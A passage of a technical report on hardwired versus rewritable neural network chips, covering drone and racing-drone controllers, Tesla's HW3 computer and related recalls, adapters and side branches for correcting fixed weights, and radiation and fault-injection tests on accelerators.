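The team trained the network under constant light, then tested landings with the hand-tuned controller under other lighting. Flickering lamps produced many more events, but the drone still landed. In the darkest setting, the camera produced almost no events, the motion estimates became wrong and the landing failed. A monitor that counted events could detect this condition without access to the network's weights.

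Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, tested a spiking system on a harder task, flying around obstacles to a target. It succeeded in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor ones. Loihi stayed on the ground with a computer that communicated with the drone by radio, because Intel's device did not work with the drone's onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX. The onboard computer ran a simulated version of the vision network.

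Loihi made 172 navigation decisions a second and used 0.81 millijoules per decision. An ordinary network for the same task used 3.02 millijoules per decision on the Jetson in its 10-watt mode and 6.55 in its 25-watt mode. All three figures exclude idle power. The Loihi figure also excludes the energy used by the radio link, which could fail in flight.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the 80% energy saving they claim for the vision network. They count about 563 million additions for the spiking version and 563 million multiply-accumulates for the ordinary one, so the spiking network skips almost no operations. The saving comes from assuming that, on a 45-nanometre chip, an addition takes 0.9 picojoules and a multiply-accumulate takes 4.6. An 8-bit multiply-accumulate on a 28-nanometre chip takes 0.39 picojoules by the figure used earlier, so quantising the ordinary network to 8 bits and running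 it on a newer chip could save more.

Spiking networks also run on ordinary microcontrollers. *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control* (2024) stabilised a Crazyflie drone using layers of 150, 100 and 80 neurons, running 500 times a second. The drone needed larger motors to carry the added microcontroller. In *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026) flew a 26-gram robot butterfly indoors with a five-dollar microcontroller. One spiking network estimated the robot's tilt and turning speed, and a second adjusted its wings.

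A spiking controller for a flying robot used 18 microjoules per decision (680 microseconds at 0.027 watts), compared with 35 microjoules for an ordinary network (1,059 microseconds at 0.033 watts). But both networks copied a conventional controller that already flew the robot, so it would be more useful to compare them with that controller. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, describes spiking flight control as an emerging technology, not yet a standard tool.

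### From camera to motor in a racing drone

The fastest flights come from racing, where a drone must pass through gates in order. In April 2025, a Delft team won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's 966-gram drone, which used one camera, reached 28 metres a second and completed two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds. Another entrant reached 12 metres a second in the main autonomous event, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

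The table follows the signal through the winning drone.

| Step | Where it runs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Crop each picture around the next gates, 90 times a second | Jetson Orin NX | Ordinary code |
| Mark the pixels that belong to a gate | Jetson Orin NX | Neural network |
| Find the gate's corners and calculate the drone's position from them | Jetson Orin NX | Ordinary code |
| Combine that position with acceleration and rotation measurements | Jetson Orin NX and flight controller | Ordinary code |
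| Convert position, speed and rotation into four motor commands, 500 times a second | Flight controller | Neural network |
| Drive each motor at the commanded power | Motor electronics | Ordinary control |

In PULP-Dronet, the neural network outputs two numbers, and ordinary code does the rest. The racing drone uses two networks with ordinary code between them, and the second commands the motors directly. This control network has three layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 10,000 weights. At 0.39 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, running it 500 times a second would take about two microwatts for arithmetic. Hardwiring it would save almost no power, since the flight controller's processor has to run anyway. The vision network needs far more computation, but Bahnam and colleagues don't report its power use.

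The team trained several control networks that balanced speed and safety differently. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development work or hardware faults. The network that won the main event completed five of seven flights. Its two crashes happened when sharp turns and vibration pushed the acceleration sensor past its limit of 16 times gravity, which corrupted the position estimate. The team added code that replaces such readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded.

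Interference from a camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the pictures in ten other flights, two of which ended in crashes. The drone once completed the course with half its pictures corrupted, because the ordinary code rejected measurements that disagreed with its position estimate. In a race against three other autonomous drones, it hit one of them because it could not detect other aircraft.

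The team could still have fixed the sensor problem if the control network had been hardwired, because the problem was in ordinary code. But the team could install its fastest control network, a retrained version of the one that won the main event, only because the weights were rewritable.

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the ordinary code with a single network that turns marked gate pixels and motion measurements into motor commands. A separate network still marks the gates. With all computing on board, the drone reached 21 metres a second and accelerations of six times gravity. It also estimated its camera's angle in flight and changed its path as the battery weakened. Engineers can read the network's estimates of position and speed and check them against other sensors. However, with less ordinary code, they have fewer places to correct a mistake without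 changing the weights.

A neural network doesn't need much hardware to control a drone's motors directly. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) put a 12-kilobyte network into standard flight software, where it ran 730 times a second on a small processor. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) flew a 1.2-kilogram drone in a square, with an external camera system supplying its position. For safety, the drone took off and landed with the conventional controller. A drone with a hardwired network could also keep a conventional controller as a fallback.

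### From simulation to flight

Most of these networks learned at least part of their task in simulation. The Abu Dhabi team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, by up to half for some networks, so that the controller would tolerate differences between the simulated and real drones. Bahnam and colleagues then compared 100 simulated flights per network with real ones. The simulator predicted finishing times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate. Every network, including the one that completed five of seven real flights, succeeded in about 90% of its simulated flights.

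Jiang and colleagues also found that their spiking system succeeded less often in real flights than in simulation, where it reached its target in 45 to 48 of 48 flights, depending on speed. They attribute the difference to the camera's narrow field of view and to inaccurate distance measurements in the training data, especially indoors. In simulation, the system did worst at the lowest speed, because distant objects produced too few events. Slowing down, the usual response to uncertainty, could therefore make this kind of system less reliable.

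Verraest and colleagues list four earlier drone racing systems that fly using images, all of which did some of their computing off the drone. In three of them, the network received computer-generated images during the real flight, based on the drone's position as measured by external cameras, so those flights tested the control of a real drone but not its vision.

Another way to close the gap is to adjust the weights after training in simulation. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* uses unlabelled real images to adjust the gate-finding network described earlier, which runs on a GAP9 chip that draws less than 100 milliwatts. The designers of a hardwired chip would have to finish this adjustment, with the final camera and lens, before ordering masks.

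### The search for a drone with fixed weights

A web search and a search of research preprints found no drone that has flown with weights fixed at manufacture. A more thorough search might find one, and companies or armed forces may have flown such drones without publishing the results. GAP8, GAP9, Loihi and the Jetson computers all load their weights into memory. El Filali and colleagues compile the weights into the microcontroller's program as constants, but anyone who can install a new program can replace those weights.

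The closest experiment used a ground vehicle. *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024) used networks built into the logic of an FPGA to drive a model race car and balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole-balancing network has 1,345 parameters. As in a hardwired chip, the circuit is specific to the network's weights, but loading a new configuration onto the FPGA can change it.

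*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) presents trained controllers that consist entirely of simple logic circuits, with no multipliers or memory blocks. They are designed for a small FPGA with 10,400 lookup tables. Such controllers would be easy to turn into a fixed chip, but their size and energy figures come from design software and provide no evidence about flight.

### How much a few dozen flights can show

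PULP-Dronet's best test result was 18 street flights without a failure, lasting about 47 minutes in total. Even if every flight had the same chance of failing, 18 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15% per flight, at 95% confidence. The most reliable racing network's 43 flights lasted roughly 15 minutes in total.

The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The racing drones were given the position and size of every gate, and the Loihi drone flew over a flat, textured floor like the one in its training data. Success in these conditions is weak evidence that the drones could cope with thin wires, low sun, rain or a bird in the flight path. The outdoor flights by Jiang and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary use, but one failure in ten would be unacceptable for a drone that flies over people.

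A team would need about 3,000 crash-free flight hours, under the conditions customers will fly in, to show with 95% confidence that a drone crashes less than once in 1,000 hours. Retraining can introduce new errors, so those hours count only for the weights that flew. A manufacturer could fly the hours using a chip with loadable weights and then build the same weights into the hardware of a second chip, provided it also showed that both chips give the same outputs and respond equally fast.

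## Cars in service and the need to change a model after sale

A hardwired chip suits a car only if the driving model can stay the same for many years. Tesla's Hardware 3 cars are a good test of whether it can, because there are about four million of them and the oldest date from 2019. Their chips have loadable weights, so Tesla could keep improving the model until it needed more than the computer could provide.

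### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla introduced Hardware 3 (HW3), a car computer built around its own neural network chip, in April 2019. According to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026), the company told buyers that every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving". Tesla charged up to $15,000 for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD requires a driver to watch the road, but buyers were paying partly for a future "unsupervised" version that would not.

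Loadable weights let Tesla sell the cars first and add abilities later. In April 2019, the software could keep a car in its lane but did not respond to traffic lights. Tesla added that ability in an update a year later. A car with the 2019 weights hardwired into its chip would still not respond to traffic lights.

On an earnings call in April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. He blamed its memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second, which is one-eighth that of its successor, HW4 (also called AI4).

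Electrek puts HW4's bandwidth at about 384 gigabytes a second, so HW3's would be about 48. If a car makes 20 decisions a second and reads every weight once per decision, HW3 could use at most 2.4 gigabytes of weights and HW4 19.2 gigabytes. Those limits leave no bandwidth for moving activations. HW3 has 8 gigabytes of memory, so a model could fit in memory and still be too large to read in time.

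A hardwired chip would not have this bottleneck, but it would not have helped HW3 owners, because the model that needs the extra bandwidth did not exist in 2019.

HW3 cars also provided an approximate test of a fixed model. 超电实验室's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防* (2026) reports that they stayed on FSD version 12.6 for 16 months, while HW4 cars moved to version 14. The older cars kept driving under supervision but missed the improvements. Comparing crash rates between the two groups would show how quickly a fixed model falls behind, but Tesla has not published such a comparison.

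### The reduced model and the reports of overheating

In late June 2026, Tesla began sending HW3 cars a smaller model called v14 Lite (San Vicente, 2026, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite*). Tesla derived it from the HW4 model to bring some of that model's driving behaviour to the older computer (Küstür, 2026, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite eski araçları zorluyor*). A wider release followed on 21 July.

Some owners then reported overheating. 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek, describes screenshots of a warning that the computer's circuit board had passed 90 °C, with one reading of 96 °C. The car switches FSD off, and the driver has to steer until the computer cools. A few owners said their computer had failed completely and that Tesla's workshop had replaced it.

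These reports are anecdotal. 超电实验室 mentions at least four owners who contacted Electrek, along with posts on social media. Küstür notes that nobody has published failure rates from before and after the update. The warning code is years older than v14 Lite, and earlier cases had other causes, such as low coolant or a blocked radiator. The wider release also came in the middle of the northern summer. Tesla has not confirmed that the update damaged any computers.

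Owners also complained about cameras and sensors, but a car can show a camera warning simply because the computer that processes the images has shut down. The existing reports don't show whether the camera or the computer failed.

If v14 Lite did cause the overheating, it exposed a weakness of loadable weights. An update can make a chip produce more heat than it did when engineers tested its cooling. A hardwired chip always runs the same calculation, so its heat output varies much less and engineers can test the cooling once.

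### The retrofit and the cancelled chip

Owners who bought FSD are supposed to get a choice between a discount on a newer car and a retrofit. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* (2026) reports that the retrofit includes new cameras as well as a new computer, so mechanics would have to partly dismantle the car. Musk suggested building "micro-factories" in large cities to keep this work out of the ordinary service centres. He did not say whether owners would pay for the retrofit.

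About four million cars could need the retrofit. At the $300 per car assumed earlier for replacing a hardwired chip, that would cost $1.2 billion, plus the cost of the cameras. Loadable weights let Tesla postpone a hardware replacement by seven years and keep improving the cars for most of that time, but they did not prevent the replacement.

HW4 may face the same problem. Musk says it is good enough for unsupervised driving, but he also announced an upgraded version with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16 and about 10% more bandwidth. *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消* (刘, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the planned start of production. On 22 November 2026, Musk said high memory prices had led Tesla to cut the planned memory to 24 gigabytes.

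In early December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned this chip, by then known as AI4.5. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) gives memory bandwidth as the main reason. Tesla's Chinese branch did not answer 刘's questions about the report. Electrek also uses the name "AI4.5" for a different computer, which Tesla has installed in some cars since January 2026.

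Bandwidth could have been the obstacle. If the 384 gigabytes a second apply to each chip, HW4 can read its full 16 gigabytes in 42 milliseconds. The new chip, with twice the memory and 10% more bandwidth, would take 76 milliseconds to read everything. It could hold a model twice as large but run it only about 13 times a second, assuming that the model uses all its weights for every decision.

IT之家 reports that Tesla is now looking at how to adapt its AI5 and AI6 chips for cars. Tesla designed both mainly for robots and data centres, and they may need extra safety measures. *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company expects its sixth-generation chip to have 80 times the computing power of the fourth. Since Tesla is planning for such growth, it can't expect its current model to last.

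Tesla's driving models are also still changing quickly. The company began releasing FSD version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026 and says that it handles safety-critical situations 25 times better than before. If even a small part of the claimed improvement is real, a car that could not receive the update would be noticeably less safe than one that had it.

### Narrower driver assistance

Most cars with neural networks use them for much easier tasks than unsupervised driving. Mobileye, an Israeli company, has supplied its EyeQ chips to carmakers since 2008 and shipped its 100 millionth in 2021. The chips mainly find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, read speed signs and trigger emergency braking. They also have loadable weights, but their task has changed far less than Tesla's. Mobileye was still shipping the EyeQ4 in 2024, six years after it first went into production cars.

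Even the tests for emergency braking have changed. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, added tests with pedestrians in 2016, cyclists in 2018 and motorcyclists in 2023. A chip hardwired for the 2016 tests might have done badly in both later tests.

However, these tests apply to new car models, and a car already on the road keeps its old rating. A carmaker could order a new hardwired chip whenever it develops a new car, which is about as often as it would choose a new chip anyway. The driver also remains responsible for braking, so an older network that misses some motorcyclists still helps in other cases. A fixed network is therefore easier to justify for emergency braking than for a robotaxi, provided nobody finds a dangerous error after the cars are sold.

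### Recalls that needed only software

Carmakers do find such errors. In the United States, they must file a recall for a safety defect even if they can fix it with a software update. The table lists three recalls from the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator.

| Company and date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2023 | 362,758 | FSD could roll through stop signs, drive straight on from a turn-only lane or respond too little to changes in the speed limit |
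| Tesla, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | The steering assistant did too little to keep drivers attentive |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Robotaxis could hit chains, gates and similar barriers |

Tesla's December 2023 recall would not have required changing a hardwired network, because it added warnings and stricter checks of the driver's attention, which ordinary code can handle. The update may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an investigation of the remedy in April 2024, after further crashes.

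The fix for the February 2023 recall would have depended on which part of the system made the car roll through the stop sign. FSD then still used more than 300,000 lines of ordinary code for driving in cities, and engineers could have changed a rule there without affecting a hardwired network. Version 12 later replaced that code with a single network that turns camera images into driving decisions. If such a network were hardwired, engineers could correct it only with new weights in a new chip, or with outside code that forces the car to stop. That code would need data about the stop sign, so the network would have to provide signs as a separate output.

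In the Waymo recall, if the network detected the chain but the planning code treated it as harmless, a code change would be enough. If the network missed the chain, a hardwired version would need new weights. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which ordinary code might use to stop the car for any solid object in its path, but a thin chain reflects few laser pulses. Waymo had updated all the affected cars before it filed the recall.

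Replacing a chip costs less per car in a larger fleet because the carmaker pays for the re-spin only once. At the $9.1 million per re-spin and $300 per replacement assumed earlier, fixing Tesla's 362,758 cars would cost $118 million, or $325 each. Fixing Waymo's 1,212 cars would cost $9.5 million, or $7,800 each. A large carmaker would spend most of the money on workshop visits, while a small robotaxi company would spend most of it on masks.

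Replacing chips would also take longer than a software update. Taalas needs two months to put a new model into silicon, and owners would then have to bring in their cars. Until a car's chip was replaced, the carmaker would have to switch off the faulty function or restrict where the car can use it.

### Adapters

A hardwired chip doesn't have to be fixed completely. An adapter adds a small rewritable correction to a layer whose weights are fixed:

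y = Wx + BAx

Here x is the list of inputs and y is the list of sums the layer produces. W is the table of fixed weights, with one row per neuron. A and B are smaller tables of rewritable weights. The layer uses A to condense the inputs into a few numbers, then uses B to spread these numbers over all the neurons.

Take a layer with two neurons and the inputs 8, 4 and 2. The first neuron has the fixed weights 0.375, −0.5 and 0, as in the earlier example, and the second has 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. Leaving out the constants, the fixed part gives:

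- first neuron: 3 − 2 + 0 = 1
- second neuron: 2 + 1 − 1 = 2

Suppose engineers find that the third input should affect the layer's output more. They set A to (0, 0, 1), which selects that input, 2. They set B to 0.5 for the first neuron and −0.25 for the second, so the corrections are 1 and −0.5. The new sums are 2 and 1.5. This has the same effect as changing the third weight from 0 to 0.5 in the first neuron and from −0.5 to −0.75 in the second, although neither fixed weight has changed.

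This adapter condenses the inputs into a single number, so its rank is 1. Both neurons receive a multiple of that number, which means that the adapter can't correct them independently for different inputs. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but takes more weights. With n inputs, m neurons and rank r, an adapter has:

r × (n + m) weights

In the small example, the adapter has five rewritable weights for six fixed ones, so there is little point in adding it. Large layers benefit much more. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, a size that occurs in Llama 3.1 8B, has 16.8 million fixed weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. At six bits each, the adapter's weights take up 98 kilobytes.

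To prepare for their compute-in-ROM design, Zhang and colleagues tested adapters of this rank in software on language models with three-valued weights. Each block of such a model has seven large weight tables, and the team tried adapters on different combinations of them. The next table shows how often a model with seven billion weights answered questions about a short text with exactly the right words.

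| Tables with adapters | Extra weights | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8% |
| Query, key, gate and up | 0.37% | 3.9% |
| Down | 0.16% | 8.0% |
| Value, output and down | 0.22% | 12.1% |
| All seven | 0.59% | 13.6% |

The position of the adapters mattered more than their size. One adapter in the right place doubled the score, while four in the wrong places had almost no effect. A chip designer has to choose the positions before manufacture, without knowing which errors will turn up later. Putting adapters on all seven tables would be safer and would take less than three times the memory of the best small set.

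The best small set of adapters more than tripled the score, but the model still got about seven in eight answers wrong by this strict measure. On a reading test that requires some arithmetic, the same adapters raised the score from 10.8 to 15.1. These experiments measured how well a model learned new tasks, not whether adapters could remove one dangerous error and leave everything else unchanged, as a recall would require.

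### A rewritable last layer

In *HaShiFlex*, the fixed layers turn each picture into 1,280 numbers, called features, and the rewritable last layer uses them to score every category. Adding a category takes 1,280 new weights, one for each feature.

*HaShiFlex* retrained only the last layer on five other image datasets: flowers, cat and dog breeds, dishes, and two sets of tiny images of everyday objects. It compared the version with coarse, power-of-two weights to the original network, with the earlier layers frozen in both. The version with 60% of its weights removed still learned the flowers, pets and dishes. Even the original network did badly on the tiny images, so enlarging them probably hurt accuracy more than the coarse weights did.

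The rewritable layer needs little space. *HaShiFlex* estimates 0.66 square millimetres for the layer's circuits and memory, out of 220 for the whole design. The real area is probably larger, because on a 7-nanometre process the memory cells for 1.28 million 32-bit weights would alone take up more than a square millimetre. Even so, the layer would occupy only around 1% of the design.

Retraining only the last layer can't fix every error. If a parked trailer and a road sign produce nearly the same 1,280 features, no set of last-layer weights can separate them reliably. Before promising a fix, engineers can check for this in software by collecting pictures of trailers and signs, calculating their features with the fixed weights and training a new last layer on those features. If the new layer still confuses the two on pictures not used in training, the error lies in the fixed layers.

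### A rewritable side branch

A side branch can correct errors further forward in the network. *YOLoC* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2022) stores most of a vision network in read-only memory and runs a small rewritable branch beside the fixed layers. The branch condenses a fixed layer's inputs, detects patterns in the condensed version and expands the result to full size. The chip adds this result to the fixed layer's output.

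This resembles an adapter, except that the middle step processes each point together with its neighbours, so the branch can learn new shapes. A typical fixed layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 patterns has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. If the branch condenses 64 channels to 16, its middle step has 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 weights, one-sixteenth as many. The condensing and expanding steps add another 2,048.

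Chen and colleagues compared the design with a fully rewritable chip of the same area. They report 14.8 times the energy efficiency for an object detector, which is close to what a car needs, and 4.8 times for a smaller image classifier. Accuracy changed by between −0.5% and +0.2% across several sets of pictures. The energy comparison favours the fixed design, though, because a rewritable chip of the same area can't hold all the weights and has to keep reloading them. A somewhat larger rewritable chip might avoid the reloading.

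Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FSDB*, argue that such a branch adapts a network only within one kind of task, because the main patterns remain fixed. Their own design makes part of every weight rewritable. Read-only memory holds a three-bit number, and two rewritable bits determine how the circuit uses it. A stored 3, for example, can act as 3, −1, 24 or −40:

- no change: 3
- first bit set: 3 − 4 = −1
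- second bit set: 3 × 8 = 24
- both bits set: 3 × 8 − 64 = −40

Several stored numbers can share the same rewritable bits to save space. In simulation, this improved accuracy on a standard set of photographs by more than 5% over earlier flexible designs with read-only memory. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work across different network architectures. But the more of a car chip's weights can be changed, the more the chip resembles one with loadable weights, with the same need for update code and protection against tampering.

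Some evidence also comes from a manufactured chip. Yu, Liao and colleagues, in *DCiROM*, measured a 65-nanometre chip with the pattern-finding layers of ResNet-56, a small image classifier, built into its circuits. The final layers run outside the chip. The next table compares the chip's accuracy with that of a full-precision network in software.

| Pictures | Full precision | Chip with fixed layers |
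|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs, ten categories | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Items of clothing | 92.7% | 90.1% |

The chip holds only one set of fixed layers, so all three tasks presumably used the same ones. That is encouraging, but the pictures are tiny and the tasks are much easier than finding a cyclist at dusk.

The same slides propose a way to make side branches smaller. A fixed weight of 1 passes its input through unchanged, so a branch can send its values through a column of ones and use the adders already in the fixed layer. In the best case, this cuts the extra area for the branch by more than half.

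### Reconfigurable blocks

Another option is to put a small FPGA block next to the fixed circuits. Das, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose this for chips that run language models in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*. The block could monitor for voltage faults and corrupted data, and engineers could reprogram it after sale to bypass a damaged or compromised circuit. The proposal concerns security and includes no measurements. Das and colleagues rate monitoring and patching as research-stage, with medium overhead in area and speed.

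In a car, such a block could correct how the rest of the system uses a network's output. For example, it could reject a "road sign" that is two metres wide and standing in the car's lane, if another sensor supplies the size and position. The block couldn't hold much of a network, because even 1,900 fixed weights would need roughly 20,000 lookup tables, by the estimate given earlier for a drone.

The block also has to be in the right place, because it can bypass only the circuits it is wired to. Designers have to choose that wiring before they know where the faults will be.

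### Which errors need a new chip

The next table lists some errors and the smallest change that might repair each one. Each change is possible only if the designers included the rewritable part it requires.

| Error or change | Smallest likely repair | When a new chip is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes too late for a pedestrian that the network detects | Ordinary code | Never for this reason |
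| The network lacks a category for a new kind of road sign | Last layer | If the fixed features don't distinguish the sign |
| The network confuses trailers with signs in low sun | Adapter or side branch | If retraining these parts doesn't separate them |
| Early layers discard thin objects such as chains | Side branch in the early layers | If only later layers are rewritable |
| A new camera produces pictures with different colours | Conversion circuit or code before the network | If the network needs detail that the conversion can't supply |
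| The task needs a larger model or more cameras | None | Almost always |
| A circuit on the chip has a design fault | Reconfigurable block | If the block can't bypass the circuit |

HW3's problem belongs in the row on larger models. An adapter would not have enabled unsupervised driving on HW3, because Tesla's newer models are much larger than its older ones.

An adapter adds its correction for every input, so even a small repair aimed at trailers can also alter the score for a pedestrian. Engineers would have to repeat the tests for all kinds of objects, just as they would after changing all the weights, and rules on software updates would still apply.

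Adapters have one safety advantage over ordinary updates. If every number in B is zero, BAx is zero and the layer gives exactly its original output. A car could therefore return to the network it was sold with by clearing a small memory, even if an update fails halfway. The original network would still contain the error that prompted the update, so the car would also need to restrict the affected function.

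### Replaceable modules

A carmaker could put the hardwired chip on a module that a workshop can replace if an error can't be fixed by changing the rewritable parts. Tesla designed its HW3 computer to fit the space and connectors of the previous one, and installed it in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. The planned move from HW3 to HW4 is harder because the cameras have to change too.

A replaceable module therefore needs stable connections to the rest of the car. The new chip has to accept the same images, use no more power and produce no more heat than the old one. The carmaker should leave some room in each of these, because a later neural network will probably be larger. A car with duplicate computers needs two new chips, which raises the cost of parts but adds little workshop time.

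Spare parts could also be a problem. A carmaker normally stores spares for ten years or more, but every correction to the weights would make its stock of hardwired modules obsolete. The carmaker could order small batches instead, but only while the factory keeps the old manufacturing process running.

Robotaxis return to a depot regularly, so their operators can exchange modules much more easily than a company whose customers are spread over a continent. Modules are also easy to exchange on small drones. The Crazyflie's neural network board already plugs into the top or bottom of the drone, so an owner could replace it at home in a minute. But the connectors add weight, and on a drone this small every extra gram noticeably increases the power the rotors need.

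## Fault and tampering tests on neural network chips

Even a network without mistakes can give wrong answers if radiation, wear or an attacker disturbs the chip that runs it. Researchers have studied this mainly on chips with rewritable weights, and how hardwiring would change the results depends on which part of the chip each fault struck.

### Simulated faults and particle beams

Most of these studies concern soft errors, in which a particle flips a bit without damaging the circuit. At ground level, the particles are mainly neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging.

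Simulation is the cheapest method. A program flips one bit, runs the network and compares the result with a fault-free run. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to flips that build up in the stored weights of networks on small processors. Other simulations model every register or logic gate of a chip, which takes longer but also covers running sums and control circuits. Simulations show which bit caused which error, but they miss faults in any part of the chip that the model leaves out.

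In a beam test, researchers put a working chip into a stream of neutrons or protons. The particles can hit any part of it, including parts that a simulation would omit. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a spiking network that recognises handwritten digits on an FPGA. In seven hours, the beam delivered as many neutrons as the chip would receive in about a million years at sea level, and 492 bits flipped in its weight memory.

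Accuracy stayed at about 82% in 20-minute runs but dropped suddenly in two of six four-hour runs. The team then simulated bit flips in the weight memory at the measured rate. These flips did not fully explain the drops, so the particles may have hit another part of the chip, but the beam test could not show which part.

### One flipped bit in a small network

Suppose a small network decides whether a car should brake. Its first neuron is the one from the beginning, with inputs 8, 4 and 2 and an output of 1.5. A second neuron has the same inputs, weights of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5, and an output of 2. The chip adds the two outputs to get a score, and the car brakes if the score is at least 2.25.

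The chip stores each weight in four bits, which stand for −8, 4, 2 and 1 eighths, so 0.375 (three eighths) is 0011. It stores each neuron's output in eight bits, also in eighths, so 1.5 (twelve eighths) is 00001100. The table shows what happens when one bit flips.

| Bit that flips | Effect | Score | Does the car brake? | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.5 | Yes | – |
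| Lowest bit of the first weight | 0.375 becomes 0.25 | 2.5 | Yes | Until the chip reloads its weights |
| Highest bit of the first weight | 0.375 becomes −0.625 | 2 | No | Until the chip reloads its weights |
| Lowest bit of the first neuron's output | 1.5 becomes 1.625 | 3.625 | Yes | One picture |
| Highest bit of the first neuron's output | 1.5 becomes 17.5 | 19.5 | Yes | One picture |
| Counter that selects the next neuron | The chip skips the first neuron, whose output stays at zero | 2 | No | One picture, or until a reset if the counter stays wrong |

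The flip that raises the score to 19.5 does no harm here because the car should brake anyway. On an empty road, the same flip would make the car brake unnecessarily.

Running sums are more vulnerable to bit flips than stored weights or outputs because they are wider, so their highest bits stand for much larger numbers. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, simulated bit flips in an accelerator with 8-bit weights and 32-bit running sums. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the network's answer. Up to 25% of flips in the registers that collect the final sums changed the answer in a simple digit recogniser, and up to 2.5% did in a better one.

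The figure rose to 30% for a network that classifies small colour photographs and is only 71% accurate without faults. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that a network with less certain answers has less margin for numerical errors. If so, faults would do the most harm on pictures that are already difficult to classify, such as a cyclist at dusk.

Control faults can also produce wrong answers without stopping the chip. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a 12-nanometre accelerator, using 100,000 faults for each of several cases. Between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults led to wrong numbers in memory, although some of these errors might be too small to change a network's answer. Faults in the unprotected controller mostly made it skip steps and deliver a wrong result, as in the last row of the table, rather than hang.

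### Wrong answers from chips that seemed to work

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of this danger in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*. They used a proton beam to test a loadable-weight design on an FPGA, together with its Linux software and external memory. The network repeatedly classified ten known pictures, in batches of 100. In one batch, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird.

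The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The system log, the power readings and a test of part of the memory showed nothing wrong. The error lasted at least 0.9 seconds, and the observation ended only when the test reloaded the FPGA on schedule. A car at 30 metres a second travels 27 metres in 0.9 seconds. A monitor that checks only whether the chip still responds would have missed all 39 errors.

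Of 6,200 checked answers, 42 were wrong, and the system stopped working seven times. The team lost the records of another 2,100 answers. All the failures began while the team was using a wider beam that also covered the external memory and other parts of the board. The memory could be the cause, but the team used the wider beam later, so the radiation the chip had already absorbed could also be the cause.

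Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, disturbed a small accelerator with loadable weights using electromagnetic pulses. They ran 1,536 trials with three networks that classify photographs. About a quarter of the pulses reduced accuracy from more than 70% to less than 5%, and accuracy stayed that low until the team reloaded the model. A fifth of the pulses made the device hang.

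Pulses also corrupted the model while the device was idle, so checking the weights only when they load is not enough. The team aimed the pulses at a spot it already knew was sensitive, so these percentages don't measure how often electrical interference would disrupt a chip in a car.

| Experiment | Chip and network | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedeschi and colleagues | 12 nm accelerator design, single layers | 100,000 simulated faults per case | 6.5–7.6% of faults gave wrong numbers |
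| Jonckers and colleagues | Accelerator design, three small classifiers | Simulated flips, number not stated | Up to 30% of flips in the final running sums changed the answer |
| Nijsink and colleagues | FPGA, spiking digit recogniser | Neutron beam, 492 flips counted in seven hours | Stable accuracy in short runs, sudden drops in two of six long ones |
| Memon and colleagues | FPGA, ResNet-20 photo classifier | Proton beam, nine failures | 42 of 6,200 checked answers wrong, seven interruptions |
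| Kučerák and colleagues | Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, three photo classifiers | 1,536 electromagnetic pulses | 25% left accuracy below 5%, 20% hung the device |

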